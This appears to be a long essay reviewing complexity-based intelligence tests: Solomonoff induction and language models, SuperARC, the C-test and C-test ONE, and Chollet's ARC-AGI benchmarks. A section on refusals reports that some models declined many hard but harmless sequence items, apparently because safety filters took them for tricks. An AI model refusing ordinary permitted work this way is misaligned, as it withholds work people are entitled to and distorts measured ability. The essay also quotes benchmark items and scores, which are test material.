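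In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that even ordinary language models, which learn from human text, approximate Solomonoff's predictor. For any text x, they build a program from the trained model, the compressed form of x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program restores x and then uses the model to generate a continuation. Each seed gives a different program, and the sum of all their weights is a computable quantity M̄(x). It cannot exceed M(x), because M(x) includes the weights of these programs and all others. Training shortens the compressed form of x, which makes the programs shorter and raises M̄(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei also show that next-word predictions calculated from M̄ match the model's probabilities, apart from a factor that is the same for every word and therefore cancels.

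Much depends on the choice of reference machine. Wan and Mei build the model's parameters into the universal machine instead of counting them toward program length, on the grounds that the parameters stay fixed after training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an ordinary machine would need more than a trillion extra bits to run the same programs. Hibbard used the same approach to build a machine around a single environment. On such a machine, it is much less surprising that the language model's predictions carry a lot of weight.

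Zenil and colleagues object to inferring accurate prediction from a rising lower bound. Suppose that M(x) is 0.5 and training doubles its lower bound, M̄(x), from 0.01 to 0.02. The approximation has improved, but 96% of the weight still belongs to programs that M̄ omits. If 0.015 of the 0.02 supports a 1 as the next bit, M̄ predicts 1 with a probability of 75%. If only 0.03 of the remaining 0.48 supports a 1, Solomonoff's prediction gives 1 a probability of 9%. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M.

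Zenil and colleagues also object more generally that training on prediction rewards a model only for matching the distribution of its training text. The loss does not list programs or weight them by length. They accept that a network could learn to do something like this by itself, and that Wan and Mei's construction is valid within its limits. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. It is about whether prediction training guarantees an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, and Zenil and colleagues have the stronger argument.

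### Twenty-six models against a simple code

Zenil and colleagues tested experimentally whether actual language models behave like Solomonoff's predictor. They listed 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A program that repeats one digit is 3.58 bits long, while the most complex rules take 20.43 bits and get about 1/117,000 of the weight. For comparison, they used the standard Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far and ignores patterns.

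A weighted mixture of predictors can never do much worse than any of its members. If the simple code has a weight of 0.10 in the mixture, the mixture needs at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits more than that code, however long the sequence. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, each on its worst sequence. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. When they extended the test to 256 digits for some of the models, three levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits behind the simple code, and three others kept falling further behind.

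The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the researchers' choice of 0.10 as the weight. The true Solomonoff predictor also includes the simple code, with a weight that depends on the length of its program. If that program takes 200 bits on the reference machine, even the ideal predictor could fall almost 200 bits behind, and all 26 models would pass. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a looser limit. A gap that kept growing steadily forever would count against a model, but 256 digits are too few to show that it would.

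Another test checked whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could explain a model's predictions. This was rejected in 80 of 91 cases, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to decide. But every program in the list is deterministic, so any predictor that gives some probability to continuations none of the programs produce would fail this test, including Solomonoff's.

The measurements undercut the idea that larger models come steadily closer to the mixture. Zenil and colleagues placed each model on a scale where 0 means its losses depend on program length as the mixture's do, and 1 means they ignore it, like those of the simple code. As the models grew, their position fell from 1.42 to 0.08 in one family and rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in another, so a study of either family alone would have reported a clear effect of size. Much of the first trend disappeared when the researchers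 put spaces between the digits.

A smaller experiment bears on compression tests directly. Zenil and colleagues chose 48 rules that generate binary sequences, showed several methods the first 16 bits of each sequence and scored their predictions of the next 64:

| Method | Loss on the next bit | Correct over 64 bits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 6.89 | 54% | 0 of 48 |
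| Context-tree weighting, a statistical compressor | 0.81 | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| Listed rules, weighted by program length | 1.81 | 65% | 5 of 48 |
| Listed rules, weighted equally | 0.70 | 75% | 8 of 48 |

The statistical compressor coded the next bit far better than the network did, but it was no better at continuing the sequence. This supports the authors' claim that coding well and finding the rule do not always go together. The digits of π illustrate the same point, since a file compressor finds no repetitions in them, although a short program prints them all. However, the method with the lowest loss in the table also extrapolated best. It did not favor short programs, so the experiment gives little support for simplicity weighting. Both methods based on listed rules also had the right answer in their list, while the network had to learn from 16 bits. These results provide little evidence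 about a model trained on trillions of words.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) takes a middle position in the philosophical dispute, arguing that even a program that creates zip files is sensitive to some structure in a text, but that compression alone does not determine what the compressor has understood. The paper compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but their compression lets them predict different things.

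### SuperARC

If ordinary compression is a weak test of whether a system can find rules, a tester can ask for the rules directly. Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and two colleagues published a test of this kind, SuperARC, in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The test-taker is given sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity, most of them binary, and must describe the pattern behind them. A good answer is a short description that also predicts what comes next.

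Such a test needs estimates of Kolmogorov complexity for short strings, where file compressors are useless. Zenil and others developed the Coding Theorem Method to make these estimates. It runs a huge number of very small programs or machines and counts how often they output each string. A string that makes up one in 1,024 outputs gets an estimate of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. This works because randomly chosen programs tend to output a string often if a short program can produce it.

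Counting works only for short strings, so the Block Decomposition Method cuts longer ones into blocks, adds up the estimates for each different block and adds a small amount for repetitions. If a block with an estimate of 10 bits occurs eight times, the total is 10 + log₂ 8 = 13 bits instead of 80. The method can miss a rule that connects one block with the next. Zenil and colleagues concede that in the worst case its estimates amount to Shannon entropy, a statistical measure they criticise language models for relying on.

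The estimates also depend on which machines the researchers run. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) argues that this choice matters much less than the theory allows, because different kinds of small machine ranked strings similarly unless they were designed to be inefficient. This gives some support to the hope that natural reference machines agree, but machines that agree about short strings may still rank agents differently.

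In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) reports that language models mostly responded to a sequence with the equivalent of "print the sequence". This is the test's main finding and it reflects poorly on the models, but he does not find it surprising because the test is so narrow. For a short binary string, printing may even be the best answer. Any rule written in English or a programming language takes dozens of bits, so a 20-bit string may have no shorter description in either, regardless of the complexity estimated by counting small machines.

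Hernández-Orallo has three further objections. First, SuperARC uses a fixed inventory of sequences, so it can leak into training data and become less useful as a test, like other benchmarks. Second, by falling back on binary strings, it treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination, although people use such knowledge whenever they recognise a pattern. Third, it doesn't require each item to be "unquestionable", that is, to have no rival continuation with a description of similar length. For example, 0100100 continues with 1 if the rule is to repeat 010, and with 0 if the runs of zeros keep growing. A model that gives the second answer may have reasoned as well as one that gives the first.

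He is not neutral, since he designed an earlier sequence test and presents its successor in the same paper. The first objection seems easy to meet, because researchers who can estimate the complexity of short strings can generate new items. The problem of rival continuations is harder. Zenil's digit experiments avoid it by scoring the probabilities a model gives to every continuation, so a model can divide its prediction between two plausible rules. This removes the need for a single right answer, but scoring still requires the right odds between the two rules, which depend on the reference machine.

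## Grading problems by program length and running time

K is uncomputable because a short program that is still running might eventually stop and print the string. Levin complexity avoids this by counting running time as well as length. It also measures how long a systematic search for the right program would take, so a tester can use it to grade a problem before anyone has solved it.

### Universal search

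Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Factoring a large number can take years, but multiplying the factors to check the answer takes a moment. Finding the rule behind a sequence is similar, because anyone can run a proposed rule and compare its output with the sequence. Leonid Levin published a universal search algorithm for such problems in 1973. In phase k, it runs every n-bit program for 2^(k−n) steps and checks the output. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and an 18-bit program gets four.

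Each phase takes at most 2^k steps in total, because the weights 2^(−n) of all programs add up to no more than one. A program of n bits that needs t steps finishes by phase n + log₂ t, rounded up, so the search finds it after a small multiple of 2ⁿ × t steps. The logarithm of that product, n + log₂ t, is the program's score. The Levin complexity of a string x is the lowest score of any program that prints it:

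Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)], over all programs p that print x.

Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is its running time in steps. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20, and so does an 18-bit program that takes 4 steps.

Universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the best factoring program is 300 bits long, universal search takes about 10⁹⁰ times as long to run. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) lists AIXI among the agents that universal search inspired.

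Counting time makes the measure computable because the tester then knows when to stop looking. Suppose the best program found so far scores 30. A 12-bit program can score lower only if it finishes in fewer than 2¹⁸ (262,144) steps, and a program of 30 bits or more cannot score lower. The tester therefore has a finite list of programs, each with a time limit, and never needs to know whether a program would eventually stop. There is always a first score to improve on, because some program contains the string and prints it.

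The penalty for time is mild. Running for a year at a billion steps per second adds only 55 bits to a program's score. But the penalty weakens the invariance theorem. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* points out, Levin complexity is independent of the machine, up to a constant, only if universal machines can simulate each other in linear time. If one machine takes 100 times as many steps as another, scores rise by less than 7 bits. If it takes the square of the number of steps, the score rises by 20 bits for a program that takes a million steps on the faster machine and by 30 bits for one that takes a billion, so no constant bounds the difference.

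Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K in their formula with Levin complexity, since few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. They also mentioned the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. Levin complexity depends only on the best program for a string, whereas the speed prior adds up the weights of all programs that fit the data to predict what comes next. Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. If two programs of equal length fit the data so far, one in 1,000 steps and the other in a million, the universal prior gives them equal weight, but the speed prior gives the faster one 1,000 times as much. If the slow program is the true source, a predictor using the speed prior needs about ten more bits of evidence to recognise it, but its predictions are computable. Either replacement would make the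 weights in Υ computable, although a tester would still have to cut off the infinite sum.

### Letter series with one defensible answer

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin complexity to build an intelligence test called the C-test. Each item is a series of letters that the examinee has to continue. Programs in a minimal programming language generate the series, and the score of the best program gives the item's difficulty. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) shows examples with complexities of 9, 12 and 14 bits, which resemble items from IQ tests. At each level of difficulty, the C-test picks series uniformly at random, as Hernández-Orallo notes in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014). The tester therefore decides how many hard items to include, whereas sampling from the universal prior would fill the test with the simplest ones.

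The C-test accepts only unquestionable series, which have no alternative rule of similar length that continues them differently. In the series a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. The two rules are about equally short, so the test excludes this series. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of them.

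Checking this requires running every program up to the relevant length, so checking a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion runs. If each extra symbol multiplies the work by the same factor, that factor is between six and seven, and checking a 20-symbol program would take about 25 quadrillion runs. The original C-test could therefore never have included items with long rules.

The C-test also grades something different from Υ, which weights environments by their complexity rather than their difficulty. In a letter series, the rule that generates the series is also the solution, so the problem and its solution are equally complex. Hernández-Orallo argues that a problem's difficulty depends on the complexity of its solution, and proposes grading interactive environments by the complexity of a policy that does acceptably well in them. In a maze with a million randomly coloured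 tiles and an exit straight ahead, the difficulty would then depend on the complexity of the policy "walk straight ahead", regardless of the tiles.

### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in 2026, replaces the minimal programming language with a language model. Programs are prompts in English or pseudocode, and the model runs a prompt by writing out its reasoning and an answer. The reference machine is no longer neutral, but it reflects the human world better. A program for a minimal machine would have to spell out the names of the English monarchs letter by letter, while a language model can continue "William I, William II, Henry I" with a prompt of a few words or none.

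The difficulty of an item is the lowest value of c(s | x) + log₂ τ over all prompts s that lead the model to the right continuation. Here x is the visible part of the sequence, τ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model uses, including its reasoning, and c(s | x) is the code length of the prompt given x, calculated as in the compression tests. A prompt of three tokens with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 has a code length of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. Counting tokens instead would assign about 17 bits to each, because the model has around 100,000 to choose from, and would treat a predictable word like a rare one. If the model needs 64 tokens to run this prompt, the score is 6 + log₂ 64 = 12 bits. If it continues the sequence correctly without a prompt, the score is log₂ τ.

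A problem's difficulty is the minimum over all possible prompts. This minimum is computable in principle, but nobody can try every prompt, so the test uses a guided search. The search may miss a prompt that gives a lower value, so the measured difficulty is an upper bound.

### One item from start to finish

The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that fits on a small graphics card. A cheap commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules. For item 0123, Hernández-Orallo's software prompted Gemini for a sequence on the theme of Michelin stars that required only recalling three lists. Gemini produced one that cycles through star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, starting with 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. Since the lists have 3, 5 and 7 entries, the pattern repeats only after 105 rounds.

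Gemini then reran the rule in separate sessions without access to the first output. Every run produced the same 70 terms, which made the item valid.

To find out how many terms an examinee would need to see, the software compared the intended rule with its rivals. Gemini reworded the rule in nine ways, seven of which reproduced the sequence, and the shortest of those was 131.5 bits long when encoded with Qwen3-14B. Gemini also wrote rival rules that match the visible terms and then diverge, and the software added mechanical ones, such as repeating the visible terms forever. For an item to pass, every rival must be at least 20.6 bits longer than the intended rule, which is the length of the shortest exception clause under the same encoding. Without this margin, anyone could defend a different answer by adding "except for the next term" to the rule. The limit for this item was therefore 152.1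 bits. After five terms, the repeating rule was only 138.9 bits long, so the item was still questionable. After 13 terms, the shortest rival was 165 bits long, and the item passed.

These comparisons use a rule's complexity for a model that has not been given the sequence. If the model were given the terms, "repeat the input" would have almost no complexity, and no item would pass.

The last stage, certification, measures the item's difficulty and checks that the reference machine can run some description of it. Qwen3-14B was given the 13 terms and had to produce the next 20. Without a hint, it got the stars and days right but returned to "sweet" after four tastes, because the visible terms contain only four. The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, led to the same mistake. The hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, worked after 1,184 tokens of output. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which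 is 10.2, to the hint's 31.6 bits gives a difficulty of 41.8 bits.

Twelve language models then took the test. Each received the 13 terms and had three attempts at the next five. An attempt succeeded only if all five terms were right. On item 0123, 14 of the 36 attempts succeeded. The most common wrong answer was the one Qwen3-14B had given, with "sweet" in place of "umami". Success on this item depends mostly on recalling that there is a fifth taste.

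### Results on fifty-one items

Gemini wrote 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 of those were certified. The items become harder for the examinees as the measured difficulty rises:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
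| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The Spearman correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that each harder item had a lower success rate. With only 51 items, the 95% interval runs from −0.87 to −0.67. This is still a strong result, because Hernández-Orallo measured the difficulties without using any of the examinees' answers. FrontierMath could report that its problems were hard but could not quantify their difficulty.

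After the test, Hernández-Orallo found three items among the 51 that the check for rivals should have excluded. Item 0133, for example, starts "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The intended rule repeats these five words, but the examinees sensibly continued the nursery rhyme. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation to −0.84, so they did not produce the result. But they show that a list of rivals written by a language model can leave out the obvious one.

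He also fitted a curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Among the ten models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the rank correlation between ability and ECI is 0.76. Much of this agreement probably comes from the difference between large and small models. The six strongest have abilities between about 133 and 160 bits and the other four between about 77 and 110, and most tests would separate these two groups.

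### The window from 190 to 380 bits

The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its fitted curve falls below one-third accuracy at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two points the model's supra-intelligence window, because it contains items that the model mostly fails but a stronger one might solve. A small model can grade these items because running a rule is much easier than discovering it.

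Item 0003, at about 201 bits, is an example. Its algorithm starts with the numbers 1 and 3. At each step, it takes the smaller number, writes down the chemical element with that atomic number, and doubles the number, starting again from zero after 118. Qwen3-14B could not continue this sequence from any hint, but it succeeded when given the full algorithm and 10,464 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to discover the algorithm from 60 terms, worked out the doubling and the limit of 118 but missed the alternation between two numbers on all three attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right every time.

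Only ten items lie above 190 bits, and only one lies above 303, so the window contains little evidence for its size. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts. That is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%, so the data do not show that the model's accuracy is below one-third throughout the window. Two of the ten items are also easier than their scores suggest. Qwen3-14B could run them only from prompts that spelled out whole lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models solved them on 78% and 61% of attempts.

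The upper end of the window marks the hardest item that Qwen3-14B certified, not a level of intelligence, so a longer search for items could move it without any change in the examinees. One of the two items at 303 bits takes the value of a snooker ball, squares it, adds digits, reverses them and applies several other steps. No model got it right on any attempt. A system that solved it would certainly be good at finding arbitrary arithmetic rules, but I doubt we could infer much from that about its ability in law or engineering.

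Rules such as cryptographic hashes create a problem for harder versions of the test. A hash can be named in one line, but its output looks random, so an item built on one would have a low measured difficulty even though no examinee would solve it. C-test ONE excludes such items because its reference machine, Qwen3-14B, cannot calculate a hash in its reasoning and so never certifies them. A stronger reference machine might be able to, and would then give low difficulty scores to practically impossible items.

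### Is 160 bits twice as much as 80?

Hernández-Orallo suggests that the abilities form a ratio scale, on which zero means no ability and one model can have twice as much ability as another. If so, changing the reference machine should only change the unit, as when converting metres to feet. He repeated the analysis using Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, and then Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine. The correlations between the twelve abilities on any two machines are at least 0.985. Straight lines fitted to them pass within 7 bits of zero, which is compatible with passing through it exactly. The abilities on Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those on Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning gives about the same values as Qwen3-14B.

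Two very small models, which scored close to zero on every machine, help pull the lines towards zero. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.94 and 0.98, and it is less certain that the lines pass through zero, although they still could. Hernández-Orallo also fixed each model's curve at full accuracy for a zero-bit item, but for Qwen3-14B at least, removing that anchor changes no ability estimate by more than 6 bits.

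Proportional abilities should give the same ratios between models on every machine. The midpoints of the published curves allow a check:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ability in bits | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |
| Sol divided by Haiku | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sol divided by Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

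GPT-5.6 Sol has almost twice the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three machines. It has about twice the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on both Qwen models, but only one and a half times on Phi-4-reasoning. Which of Haiku and Flash-Lite ranks higher also depends on the machine. The scale seems roughly proportional, but not precisely enough to trust a particular ratio.

The difficulties of single items change far more than the abilities do. One item is the sequence o-1, o-2, o-3 and so on. Phi-4-reasoning continued it without a hint, for a score of 8 bits, while Qwen3-14B needed the hint "US officer pay grades", for a score of 66. A sequence based on the daily Islamic prayers scored 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning. A change of unit can't explain these opposite shifts of more than eightfold, because it would scale every item's difficulty by the same factor. The abilities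 agree much better because each one averages over dozens of items, so the quirks of individual items partly cancel.

Difficulty also predicts success less well when it is measured on the other two machines. The correlation weakens to −0.72 on the 38 items that Phi-4-reasoning certified and to −0.53 on the 32 that Qwen3-8B certified. Neither machine certified any item above 190 bits. On Qwen3-8B, the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol reaches one-third accuracy only at 283 bits, so its upper part is an extrapolation and the model has no window. Taking each item's lowest score across the three machines reduces the effect of gaps in one machine's knowledge. Hernández-Orallo shows that this gives 62 items and a correlation of −0.79. But only Qwen3-14B certified the ten hardest items, so their scores still depend on it alone.

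Even on a perfect ratio scale, a ten-bit gain in ability would not mean that a model searches a thousand times as much. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps in a universal search, and Hernández-Orallo sees this as a well-founded way to quantify the pace of AI progress. But a universal search through 160 bits would take about 10⁴⁸ steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol solves roughly half the items at that level with at most 16,000 tokens each, so it clearly does not search blindly. Nobody has yet compared these abilities with the computation used to train or run the models.

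### Simpler measures of difficulty

Some measures that take much less computation predict success almost as well, which raises the question of what the theory adds. One is the length in characters of the rule with the lowest bit total for the whole sequence, which has a correlation of −0.70 with success. The bit total itself has a correlation of −0.69, and the difference from −0.79 is within sampling error.

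Hernández-Orallo replies that character counts work only on items that have already passed the other checks, which themselves use the cost in bits. Among the harder half of the items, his measure also predicts the results of the six strongest models better than the length of Gemini's original rule (−0.48 against −0.31). On the other two reference machines, character counts do considerably worse than his measure. I find this a convincing defence of measuring cost with a language model, since two descriptions of the same length can require very different amounts of knowledge from the model.

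The time term distinguishes Levin complexity from plain description length, but it barely affects the correlation, which is −0.79 with the term and −0.78 without it. The reference machine never used more than 12,000 tokens, so time could add at most 13.6 bits to scores that run up to 380. Hernández-Orallo accepts that plain description length would work just as well here, but keeps the time term for theoretical reasons and because long agentic tasks may use far more tokens. Even a million tokens would add only 20 bits, though. In practice, C-test ONE has tested conditional description length, and whether running time helps to grade problems remains open.

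### Refusals counted as failures

Anthropic's models often refused to answer. Hernández-Orallo suspects that their safety filters mistook the more cryptic sequences for attempts to trick the model. The refusals mostly affected hard items, including eight of the ten above 190 bits. He therefore used a setting in which another model answers when the original one refuses, and counted any remaining refusals as failures. About two fifths of the replies attributed to Claude Fable 5.1 came from the substitute, so its score partly reflects the substitute's performance.

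Replies that ran out of tokens before giving an answer also counted as failures. This happened in 73 of GPT-5 nano's 213 attempts on the 71 unquestionable items and in 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's. Doubling Sonnet's token limit did not reduce its share of cut-off replies. Leaving out the missing answers of the Anthropic models with a substitute does not change the correlation between difficulty and success, so the grading of the items seems reliable. The scores of individual models seem less reliable, and a forecaster who plotted them over time could mistake a change in a safety filter for a change in ability.

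### Sequences without human scores

The test consists only of sequences, so, like a compression test, it cannot measure exploration or long-term planning. A narrow program can also do well on such items. *On the universality of cognitive tests* describes a small Perl program, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. C-test ONE would be harder for a narrow program because it draws on many subjects, from crochet to constitutional law, but a developer could still train a model on millions of generated sequences. Hernández-Orallo regards sequences as a first step and suggests small games next, graded by the least combined program length and running time needed to describe a winning policy.

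No person took the test, so the abilities have a unit and a plausible zero but no human reference point. Nobody knows whether a typical adult would score 30 bits or 130. The score is hard to guess from the items, because most people could continue the days of the week, but many would not know the fifth taste, and few would track two doubling atomic numbers through 60 terms. All the items are in English and mostly reflect Western culture, so a human median would also depend on where the volunteers grew up.

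Closing this gap would take little time or money. At three minutes per item, a volunteer could finish all 51 in about two and a half hours, and Hernández-Orallo estimates that the Gemini calls for a new set of 100 valid items cost about 140 dollars. The human score would apply to only one reference machine, so a tester who later switched to a stronger machine for harder items would have to measure it again.

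## Proxies built from human tasks

Researchers can get the human scores that C-test ONE lacks by starting with tasks that people do or can quickly learn. But they then give up Legg and Hutter's aim of covering every computable environment.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the best-known tests of this kind, does not regard that as a loss. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and calls a human frame of reference necessary. A system can only learn from data if it starts with some assumptions about the data, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. People are born with assumptions that suit the world they live in, so they learn human tasks quickly. Those assumptions would be little help with a randomly drawn BF program.

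### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen range of tasks. For a single task, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

All three terms refer to S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input.

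- Priors = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience = the sum over all training steps of [K(S | system) − K(S | system, new data)] / K(S). Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system counts.
- Generalisation difficulty = K(S | initial system, T) / K(S), where T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. This is the share of the solution that neither the system nor the training examples supply.

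The full formula multiplies this ratio by the required skill and by the value the tester places on the task. It then averages over tasks and possible courses of training, and a course that fails to produce the skill counts as zero.

Suppose S is 100 bits long and two systems learn the task. A novice starts with 20 of the bits and gets 40 from training. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.4, so its ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A specialist starts with 60 bits and gets 20 from training. Its difficulty is 0.2, so its ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The novice scores higher although both end up equally skilled. Deep Blue would score zero on chess, because its designers built in the whole solution and left nothing to generalise. Legg and Hutter's gigantic look-up table would score zero for the same reason.

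Chollet also departs from the universal prior's preference for simple rules. In one of his examples, a system sees that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if positive", which fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for future uncertainty takes extra bits. Solomonoff's predictor partly avoids this problem because it keeps the longer program in its mixture and shifts weight to it after the error.

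The formula is incomputable because every term contains K. It is also harder to approximate than K, because priors and experience are differences between two estimates of K, and further searching can raise or lower those differences. Chollet suggests that developers could optimise "a computable approximation" of the formula, but he concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. For a language model, a tester would have to find the shortest program that produces each task's solution from the model's billions of parameters.

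Some readers also doubt the definition behind the formula. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, describes efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense amounts to nothing more.

### Coloured grids

Chollet published a test alongside his definition of intelligence, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One rule might complete a symmetrical pattern, and another might move a red object until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and has to draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. They have three attempts to get the output exactly right.

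The corpus has 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, of which Chollet kept 200 private. The tasks avoid language and learned symbols. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It consists of knowing that objects persist and move as wholes, knowing that some objects pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry.

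A system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves, which isn't calculated from any of the three terms in Chollet's formula. The best argument that the test still reflects the formula is that it tries to hold those terms constant instead of measuring them. If all test-takers start with the same core knowledge and see the same three examples of each new task, their priors and experience are about equal, and the one that solves more tasks is the more efficient learner.

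That works reasonably well for comparing people, but language models do not start with the same priors. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that developers' models have learned the format. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3. The test encodes colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt did not name the test or explain the encoding. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Such training raises the test score, whereas in Chollet's formula it would raise the priors and so lower the score.

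The charge is therefore mostly right about the published percentages. The formula did influence which tasks Chollet wrote and correctly describes how a high score can mislead, but nobody has calculated the correction it requires.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the original.

### Games without instructions

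In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and selecting a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the test requires exploration, which compression tests and letter series do not. ARC Prize built 135 games, of which 25 are public. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes training on games similar to the public ones less useful.

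The designers used program length once, to check that the games differ. They rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This filter is weak because few pairs would meet that condition. If the separate solutions are 1,000 lines each, the joint program can have at most 1,000 lines, so the second game must need no extra code. If they are 1,000 and 3,000 lines, the joint program can have at most 2,000, making it shorter than the solution to the longer game alone. That is impossible if that solution was already as short as possible.

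The score measures something close to Chollet's experience term, because it counts the actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels weigh more: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people scores 6/15 × 1/4, or 10%.

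ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. A model that improved from needing fifty times as many actions as the baseline to needing six times as many would still score zero, then jump to 100% if it reached the human level. This is a serious drawback for forecasters because much of a model's progress doesn't change its score.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games because it tested each game on ten members of the public and accepted only games that at least two of them completed. The human baseline for the number of actions is roughly the median among only the players who finished the level. If three of the ten completed a game, the median participant would have scored below 100% on it. The designers also wanted games that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the gap between humans and AI at launch does not estimate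 the gap on an ordinary sample of tasks.

That phrase comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which also predicted that the new score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

### From 0.5% to two different records

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Reasoning models followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and OpenAI reported a score of 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 therefore measures gains from a kind of training that compression tests seem largely to miss.

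ARC Prize reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a cost of 20 cents per task. Entrants had strict computing limits, so this figure is weak evidence of what the largest commercial models could do.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with another.

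The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on the 55 games it uses for commercial models:

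| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
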